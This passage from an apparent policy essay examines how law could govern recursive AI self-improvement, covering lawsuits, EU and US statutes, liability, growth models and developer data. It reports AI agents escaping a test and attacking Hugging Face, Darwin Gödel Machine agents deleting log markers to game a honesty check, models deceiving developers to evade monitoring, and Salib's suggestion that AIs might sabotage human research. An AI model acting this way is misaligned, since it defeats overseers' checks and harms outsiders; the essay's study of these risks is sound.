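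General law can also apply to experiments that harm outsiders. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state relies on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community, and on a statute against unfair business practices. Both laws are much older than modern AI and can apply even if the company has sold nothing.

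The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it published a technical report and an independent one. A win for California would show that careless testing is already unlawful. But the state could sue only after the attack, and many people who want legislation before the research continues want a public body with the power to refuse such an experiment before it starts.

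### Use inside the company

The EU Act is weakest on models that a company uses but doesn't release. One recital says the Act's duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't "essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and don't affect people's rights. Whether this would exempt a model that builds the next commercial model is debatable, because customers would never use the internal model but would not get the product without it.

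The code of practice defines use of a model to include the developer's own use. This suggests the code was written with internal deployment in mind, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover.

Internal use can also fall under the Act when a company puts an AI *system* into service, which means first using it in the EU for its intended purpose, even if the company never sells it. If the system is high-risk, the company then has duties under the Act. The high-risk list includes systems that influence promotions or dismissals but not systems that do AI research, so a system that designed its own successor would face looser rules than one that helped decide promotions.

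California's SB 53 applies to AI developers' internal use of their models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule.

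Developers must report some warning signs separately. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if someone's life is in imminent danger.

SB 53 does not treat self-improvement itself as a reportable incident. A company could let its models design their successors, describe its precautions in its safety framework and comply fully with the law. The largest penalty, $1 million per violation, is small for companies with revenues in the tens of billions. The law's protection for employees who report dangers may do more, because employees know things that don't appear in a summary.

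New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

An analysis in The National Law Review argues that most current frameworks assume a human can observe a system, evaluate it and step in. Recursive self-improvement weakens that assumption because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one. The analysis suggests borrowing from financial regulation, where brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. An AI developer would appoint a senior person with the authority to pause a system, and would record a human's approval before a model modified itself or built its successor.

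Regulators have punished firms for losing control of software. In 2012 a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm later paid a $12 million penalty for lacking adequate controls, and nobody had to prove that a person intended the trades. But this was an ordinary program, which a supervisor could have understood by reading the code. A self-improving system may be one that nobody fully understands, so making a named supervisor answerable for it would help only if that person was willing to stop the work.

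### Release and later changes

More duties apply once a model is public. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so a developer that changes its model a little every day has some freedom over when to report.

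For high-risk systems, the EU Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

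For example, a hiring tool could change how much weight it gives different qualifications every month without a new assessment, as long as it stayed within limits that the provider had documented. It would need a new assessment if it learned on its own to judge applicants' personalities from video. Providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its next training data.

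The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The duties on general-purpose models are already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about such a model, get access to it or order its recall, but it can't require approval before release.

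China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Like the EU's rules for high-risk systems, these requirements apply to the service, not to the research that produced it.

Two California bills address who checks a developer's claims. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow conduct rules. Both bills resemble Ball's proposal for private verification, and share its weakness if the certifiers depend on the companies they certify.

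The federal government introduced a security review for advanced models in August 2026, but The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes it as voluntary, with unclear parameters. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it creates no duty enforceable in court.

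A company that publicly claims to keep such a promise may still take on a legal duty, because false public claims can be unlawful. California's case against OpenAI depends partly on this. The attorney general's office says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

### How a regulator can approve changes in advance

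Medical regulators already deal with products that change themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale and normally reviews significant changes too. A program that kept improving with new data would therefore need repeated submissions. In 2022 Congress authorised change control plans, which can avoid this, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on them for devices that use AI.

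The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes each intended change and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the program, and release the update. It also assesses the risks of the changes, separately and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

Suppose that a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist can examine the most urgent ones first. Its plan allows retraining on images from new makes of X-ray machine. After each retraining, the program must find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the healthy ones. The figures are illustrations, but the plan would work like this:

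| Proposed change | Test result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on images from a new machine | Finds 95%, wrongly flags 9% | The manufacturer can release the update |
| Retrain on images from another machine | Finds 96%, wrongly flags 14% | The manufacturer can't release it under the plan |
| Look for lung cancer as well | The plan has no test for this | A new submission |
| Diagnose patients without a radiologist | The plan has no test for this | A new submission |

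In the second case, the program gets better at finding collapsed lungs but still fails because it would send too many healthy patients to the front of the queue. The last two changes need a new submission regardless of performance because they change what the device is for.

A plan of this kind suits bounded self-refinement, but it can't list the results of open-ended self-improvement in advance. Even with a fixed set of *k* optional changes, a system could end up as any of 2ᵏ versions. Five changes give 32 versions, which a manufacturer could test one by one, while 30 give more than a billion. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no fixed set, because its agents proposed new features for themselves in each round.

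A regulator could instead approve any change that passed a test, without asking what the change was. This might work for the X-ray program, since it has one narrow purpose and doctors know what a good result looks like. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so the test would have to cover everything it might learn to do. Open-ended systems can also change the standard they use to evaluate themselves. And the FDA's approval depends on the device keeping its intended use, while people pursuing recursive self-improvement hope for new abilities.

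Change control plans could still govern part of the process. A plan might let an agent revise its notes and file-editing tools but not its permissions or the test used to evaluate it. Such a plan would have allowed some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's most useful improvements.

### When a changed system does harm

Courts would have to apply general principles to most harm from self-improving systems. In negligence, a victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. If a precaution costs *B* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *P*₀ to *P*₁, leaving it out is negligent when

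*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Suppose better isolation for an experiment costs $3 million and cuts the chance of an escape from 2% to 1%. If an escape would do $400 million of damage, the isolation prevents an expected loss of $4 million, so a careful developer would pay for it. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, but they do weigh the same factors.

The responsibility gap that worried Matthias may be narrower than he thought, because courts usually ask whether a developer could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A developer that lets an agent rewrite its own code and leaves it a route to the internet can foresee that the agent might break into other computers, especially after July 2026. The victim would only have to show that people had been careless in giving the agent those permissions or in failing to watch it.

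*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) also describes a California law that prevents developers from defending themselves by claiming that their AI acted autonomously. Developers can still use other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. A gap therefore remains, because negligence law would leave the loss with the victim if a developer took every reasonable precaution and the system still did harm.

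Product liability can close that gap because it can apply without proof of carelessness. In the United States, a victim generally has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker's control. If a system was safe when sold and became dangerous through its own changes, the maker seems to escape liability under this rule. The victim could argue that the original design was defective because it let the system make unsafe changes without a check. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product.

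The EU has dealt with both problems in a new directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts assessing a defect to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software updates under their control. However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and applies only to products that someone has supplied, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, a company attacked by experimental agents.

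Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, since a company can't pay more than it has. A precaution that costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save the public an expected $10 billion. A company with $1 trillion in assets would save itself only an expected $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade it to pay for the precaution.

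Insurance might normally cover the difference, and an insurer would insist on precautions. But according to an Anthropic securities filing of 10 November, as reported by Athrappully, the entire insurance industry might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. In the disasters that most worry people who want the law to come first, there might also be nobody left to sue. General law is much better suited to an agent that breaks into one company than to an irreversible loss of control.

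### Asking a court to stop the research

Several plaintiffs now want courts to act before such a disaster happens. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on children, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

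On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to young users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict its development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No company can yet guarantee this for very capable models, so such an order could amount to a ban. It would also be an odd remedy for the alleged harm, because courts normally fit an order to the wrong that a plaintiff has proved, and a chatbot can encourage self-harm without being able to improve itself.

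The most ambitious case is a lawsuit that four non-profits filed in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names them as Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that the danger could grow as companies rely on their own models to develop the next ones. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had wanted something milder than the Sanders–Casar bill, but this lawsuit would also halt frontier development.

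Athrappully reports that the non-profits want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. The court order they seek would also forbid work on AI that continuously improves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Such an order would achieve much of what people who want the law to come before the research are asking for, without waiting for Congress.

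The case relies on the same unfair-competition statute as California's. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits claim they had to divert resources from other work (Associated Press, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Boston 25 News). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, provided the organisation spent the resources responding to the harmful practice and not preparing its lawsuit.

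Proving that the future danger justifies a halt now will be harder. A court can forbid conduct before it does damage, but it will normally want evidence that serious harm is likely and imminent. The complaint cites past break-ins and the executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI goes very badly. These warnings make it difficult for the companies to claim that nobody saw the danger coming, but they don't show that the next model will cause serious harm. If the warnings help to win the case, executives may be less candid in future.

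A judge enforcing an injunction would also have to supervise research at five companies, perhaps for years, without a regulator's staff or expertise. The California attorney general's narrower case over a specific attack seems more likely to succeed, and a ruling on what counts as careless testing would help developers everywhere.

### Two narrower measures in Congress

Some members of Congress want to add specific powers to existing law without banning any research. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can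 cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

The bill would let the government act before an accident, and the "throttle" option is useful because an official may be more willing to slow a system than to switch it off. But a switch works only on machines the developer controls, so it would not stop copies the system had made of itself elsewhere. The secretary also works for the president, who might not want the power used. Trump has at least said he favours kill switches, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, so this bill may be easier to pass than a ban.

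The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes the other measure, a special committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. Two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, had already asked for a Senate-only committee in September. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, quotes Luján's complaint that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". The Senate committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the existing committees without replacing them.

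Congress's earlier working groups on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. A new committee would probably need the power to write bills as well as recommend them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that power from 1946 to 1977 and dominated American nuclear policy for much of that time. Other committees would then have to give up some of their authority over AI, which Luján carefully avoids requiring in his proposal.

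Investigations can start sooner. Democrats gain subpoena power in January, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Existing committees could then demand documents about automated research, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's review.

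## How fast self-improvement could outrun lawmaking

Subpoenas can go out in January, but a statute usually takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, just over 39 months later, and its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models because the original proposal had none.

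Some laws pass faster. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, although its sponsor had already spent much of 2024 on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But legislatures rarely move that fast until something terrible has happened, and people who want the law to come first worry about a disaster that no later law could repair. Their case is strongest if AI could change drastically in the one to three years that a law normally takes.

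AI could change a good deal in 39 months even if nothing accelerates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as productive. They multiply these factors and round down to get a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute, which would grow nearly 1,800-fold over the 39 months. Capability may grow much more slowly, and they don't claim to know how it relates to effective compute. Self-improvement would mainly speed up the gains from better algorithms.

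### A simple model of the feedback

A common model of this uses one number, *r*, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Quality here means efficiency, so software that is twice as good needs half the computing power to get the same result.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. When the software doubles in quality, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. But the easy improvements have gone, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

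time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If it is below 1, research slows down even though AI does all of it. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
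| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |

With *r* at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. This meets the strict definition of an intelligence explosion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No real system can reach infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction normally bends such a curve into an S-shape long before then, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

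The same model shows how much more efficient the software would be by the time a law was ready, if legislators started work on the day AI took over the research:

| Time the law takes | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, like SB 53 | 3.4 times | 4 times | 4.9 times |
| 24 months | 7.6 times | 16 times | About 190 times |
| 39 months, like the EU AI Act | 16 times | About 90 times | No finite answer |

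The value of *r* hardly matters over one year, but over two years it determines whether legislators would still recognise the field. The argument from speed therefore depends on both how strong the feedback is and how slowly the legislature acts. A legislature that could reliably act within a year would risk much less by being wrong about *r*.

### What could hold it back

The model leaves out most of the things that slow real research. A training run takes weeks regardless of the researcher's ability. Computing power is also scarce, and experiments use a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend a lot of time waiting. The speed of self-improvement therefore depends heavily on whether extra researchers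 can make up for scarce computing power. Two economists tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

Some improvements are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to improve and progress then stalls. AI might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check.

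Assuming a fixed stock of computers, by contrast, understates the speed of progress, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. This loop is slower because someone has to build the data centres.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts several of these frictions into one formula. He asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability grows or fades as it passes through successive models. The answer depends on a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

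*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and integration into the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

For example, let *a* be 2 and *σ* be 1. If 40% of the benefit gets through the company's checks and queues, *R* is 0.8. If the company reorganises its reviews so that 60% gets through, *R* rises to 1.2, and the company has crossed the threshold without building a more capable model. Burtsev concludes that the change need not happen at any particular level of capability, which is a problem for laws that would take effect at a set level.

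Rapid progress doesn't prove that a company's *R* has risen above 1. In Burtsev's simplest version, buying more computers speeds up research without changing *R*. A loop with *R* only slightly above 1 also looks like ordinary progress at first.

In his model, the length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains compound. However much research a company does, a gain can't compound until a finished AI system includes it, so an extra gain grows by at most a factor of *R* per cycle. If *R* is 1.5, the gain takes about ten months to double with a six-month cycle and less than two months with a one-month cycle. A waiting period would slow the growth by lengthening the cycle, but it would not bring *R* below 1.

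The growth may also end on its own as a line of research runs out. If *a* and *χ* stay the same, *R* in Burtsev's example falls in proportion to the distance left to the limit, so a loop that starts with *R* at 1.5 drops to 1 after covering a third of that distance. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away.

His result about groups of companies is probably the most useful one for a regulator. If two developers each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.4 from the other's through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the *R* for the pair is 1.1. A regulator that examined each company separately would find two fading loops and miss that the combined loop is growing. Burtsev presents his simulations as demonstrations, not forecasts, and no one has yet measured *a*, *χ* or *σ* at a real company.

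### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues do try to put real numbers on the feedback. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. It would if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research serves as *r* and is estimated from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and experimental computing used to improve it, so the estimated return is about 1.

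Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, those points have to roughly double research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15%. From engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half.

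They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but that it has been getting stronger and could soon cross the threshold. This conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimates they list for frontier models range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. If research inputs triple each year as before, the low estimate raises the threshold to about 18% per point, while the high estimate lowers it to about 7%, which would mean the feedback is already self-sustaining.

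The calculation also has errors in the other direction. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, the return on them is lower than 1. Another weakness is that the 9% comes from people's impressions of their own productivity.

A loop can fall short of the threshold and still matter a lot to legislators. If each gain returns a fraction *k* of itself, and the supply of people and chips keeps growing steadily, progress eventually runs at

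1 / (1 − *k*)

times the speed it would have without the loop. The figures above make *k* about 0.59 (9% per point times 6.5, the factor that links efficiency to the index), for a speed-up of about 2.4 times. This is a rough extension of the calculation and treats every quantity as constant. But it is in line with the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic and put down mostly to AI. With a speed-up of 2.4, a legislature that planned for three years of progress would get about seven years' worth, with no intelligence explosion at all.

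### What the developers measure

Most of the data come from the developers. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI.

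*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is METR's outside assessment of the risk report Anthropic published in February. METR was wary of surveys like this because its own research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

Timed tests are less vulnerable to wishful thinking. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the program run about three times as fast as the original. By April 2026 its best model made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The improvement within a year is striking, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the program was to begin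 with, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

Anthropic has also tried to measure its models' judgement. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whose idea was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models had become good at catching mistakes, but a company that always followed their advice would have abandoned many good decisions.

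OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

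These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and three agents that run all day may still accomplish less than one person. OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

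OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028, three months after the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect. The European Commission proposed those duties when the best language models could barely write a working program.

### Engineering and judgement

The most demanding outside test produced less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work.

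The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas closely resembled the authors' own, but they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the same faults as the authors and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

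Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already spent months answering the question in their own way. Lack of time doesn't explain the agents' failures, though, because both agents stopped early with more than half of their model budget unspent. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

If AI can do the engineering but can't supply the judgement, people limit how fast research can go. Suppose judgement takes up 20% of a researcher's time. Even if AI did the other 80% instantly, research would go at most five times as fast. If judgement takes up 5%, the limit is 20 times. Anthropic puts the share spent on choosing a direction at a single-digit percentage, which would put the limit above ten times. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

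The rejected papers make Anthropic's percentage look too low. The agents made mistakes throughout the project, rather than at a separate stage called "choosing a direction". They didn't notice that a dataset was too small, that a result proved nothing or that it was time to start again. If good research needs that kind of judgement every few hours, people can't supply it in a small fraction of their time.

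### Whether an AI system would refuse

So far the argument has assumed that an AI system able to build a better one will do so. The usual reason for thinking this is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most such systems would have good reason not to. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that a more capable successor endangers the system that builds it, just as very capable AI endangers people. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system would behave.)

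He imagines that people train a system to make paper clips and that, in the process, it comes to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor on the same objective, and the successor finds that casting clips works better than bending them. This is progress on the original objective but a disaster for the first system's actual goal, because all the metal now goes into casting.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A system therefore can't pass on its goals just by copying the objective it was trained on. It would have to solve the alignment problem first, and Salib sees no reason that would be much easier for an AI than for people.

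The outcome depends on which abilities a system gains first. Seeing the danger is probably easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving on the best existing AI is harder, and aligning the result is harder still. A system that gained the abilities in this order would understand the risk and hold off on improving itself until it could do so safely. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

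At present, people at AI companies decide to build the next model, and the current model does the parts of the job they give it. Salib notes that even GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might be dangerous to a less capable one, so being able to state the argument evidently doesn't lead a system to act on it. He could reply that today's models don't have strong enough goals of their own to protect, but then his argument doesn't apply to them. In a footnote, he sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, and calls them a serious danger. Much of what developers are doing now falls into that category.

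Salib's argument is also weaker for improvements that leave a system's goals alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model frozen and improved its own tools for editing files, which poses little threat to anything the model might value. He accepts that moving to faster hardware would also be relatively safe for a system.

And refusing may not protect a system that its developer is going to replace anyway. The system might do better to help and try to influence its successor's values. Salib suggests that such systems could instead work together to sabotage human research, such as by corrupting data or planting bugs. That might give legislators more time, but the sabotage would be a much more urgent problem than the speed of research. Although his argument makes it seem less likely that an AI will improve itself on its own initiative, it gives little reason to expect company-directed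 research to slow down.

### How much warning legislators would get

The tables above assumed that legislators start work on the day AI takes over the research. In practice, they would have to notice the change first. With *r* at 1.5, the second doubling ends after nearly 11 months, and the only sign of acceleration by then is that it took 4.8 months, while the first took 6. Many people would call that noise. If a legislature started then and needed a year, the software would end up almost 100 times as efficient as when AI took over. With *r* at 0.7, if the legislature again started after the second doubling and needed a year, the software would end up eight or nine times as efficient.

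*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes, without using a formula, that it may be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. The report adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, which is patchy.

Legislators who wait for proof of acceleration would therefore lose much of the time in which a law could help. That is a good reason to start writing one now, but a weaker reason to stop the research in the meantime, because most of the evidence from 2026 is of a loop that still needs people at many points. If that remains true for another two years, Congress could pass a law while the research continues. Nobody can promise that it will, and someone who thinks the loss would be irreversible may not want to rely on it.

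An emergency order could take effect faster than a statute, but it might achieve less than it appeared to. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. An order against a single dangerous model could likewise shift most of its chips to the next most capable model.

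If every developer reported regular figures, people would at least notice sooner when self-improvement sped up. OpenAI says companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and it has voluntarily begun doing so. How fast that progress appears depends heavily on the measure. In OpenAI's figures, agent running time has soared, but agents still do very little of the planning.

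## Whether systems that change themselves stay safe

Self-improvement could be dangerous even if it stayed slow, because a system might become a little less safe each time it changed. But research on self-improvement might teach people how to make AI safer, in which case stopping it would mean losing some safety too.

Regulators usually test a product before approving it for use. A crash test is informative because the factory keeps making the same car. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review, points out that self-evolving agents undermine this kind of testing, because the system in use may no longer be the one that was tested. The review is an unfinished draft that has not been peer reviewed, but this point doesn't depend on the review's authority.

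Small risks add up over many changes. Suppose an agent passes its tests, each later change has a probability *e* of breaking some safeguard, and nothing repairs it. The probability that the safeguard still works after *k* changes is

(1 − *e*)ᵏ

If *e*, the chance that a change breaks the safeguard, is 0.1%, the safeguard is 99.9% likely to survive one change but only about 45% likely to survive 800. If someone repeated the tests after every change and caught nine in ten of the failures, the chance of surviving 800 changes would rise to about 92%. These numbers are illustrations. Real changes aren't independent of one another, and some might make an agent safer, so only experiments can show whether agents tend to become more or less safe as they change.

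### How safety gets lost

One danger is that the score rewards the wrong change. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves the program around a language model. Zhang and colleagues were using it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When working from a very long text, the model sometimes claimed that it had run a set of tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none. The researchers made the program add a marker to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had made up the result.

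One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 honestly, partly by deleting claims about tools it hadn't used. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, by removing the markers it had been instructed not to change. The check then found nothing wrong, though the fault remained. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, so this agent would have been more likely to have offspring than the honest one. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They saw no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

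Safety can also decline when the score is reasonable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word "misevolution" for self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

To test changes to weights, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They ran it for 200 steps on two Qwen models with 7 billion weights each and tested the models' safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell, even though the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. A likely explanation is that this training rewards solving problems and never rewards declining one, so the model gradually forgets to refuse, much as SEAL forgot earlier passages.

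Memory can mislead an agent without any change to the model. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 it was relying on the rule that refunds bring high ratings, and its safety had collapsed.

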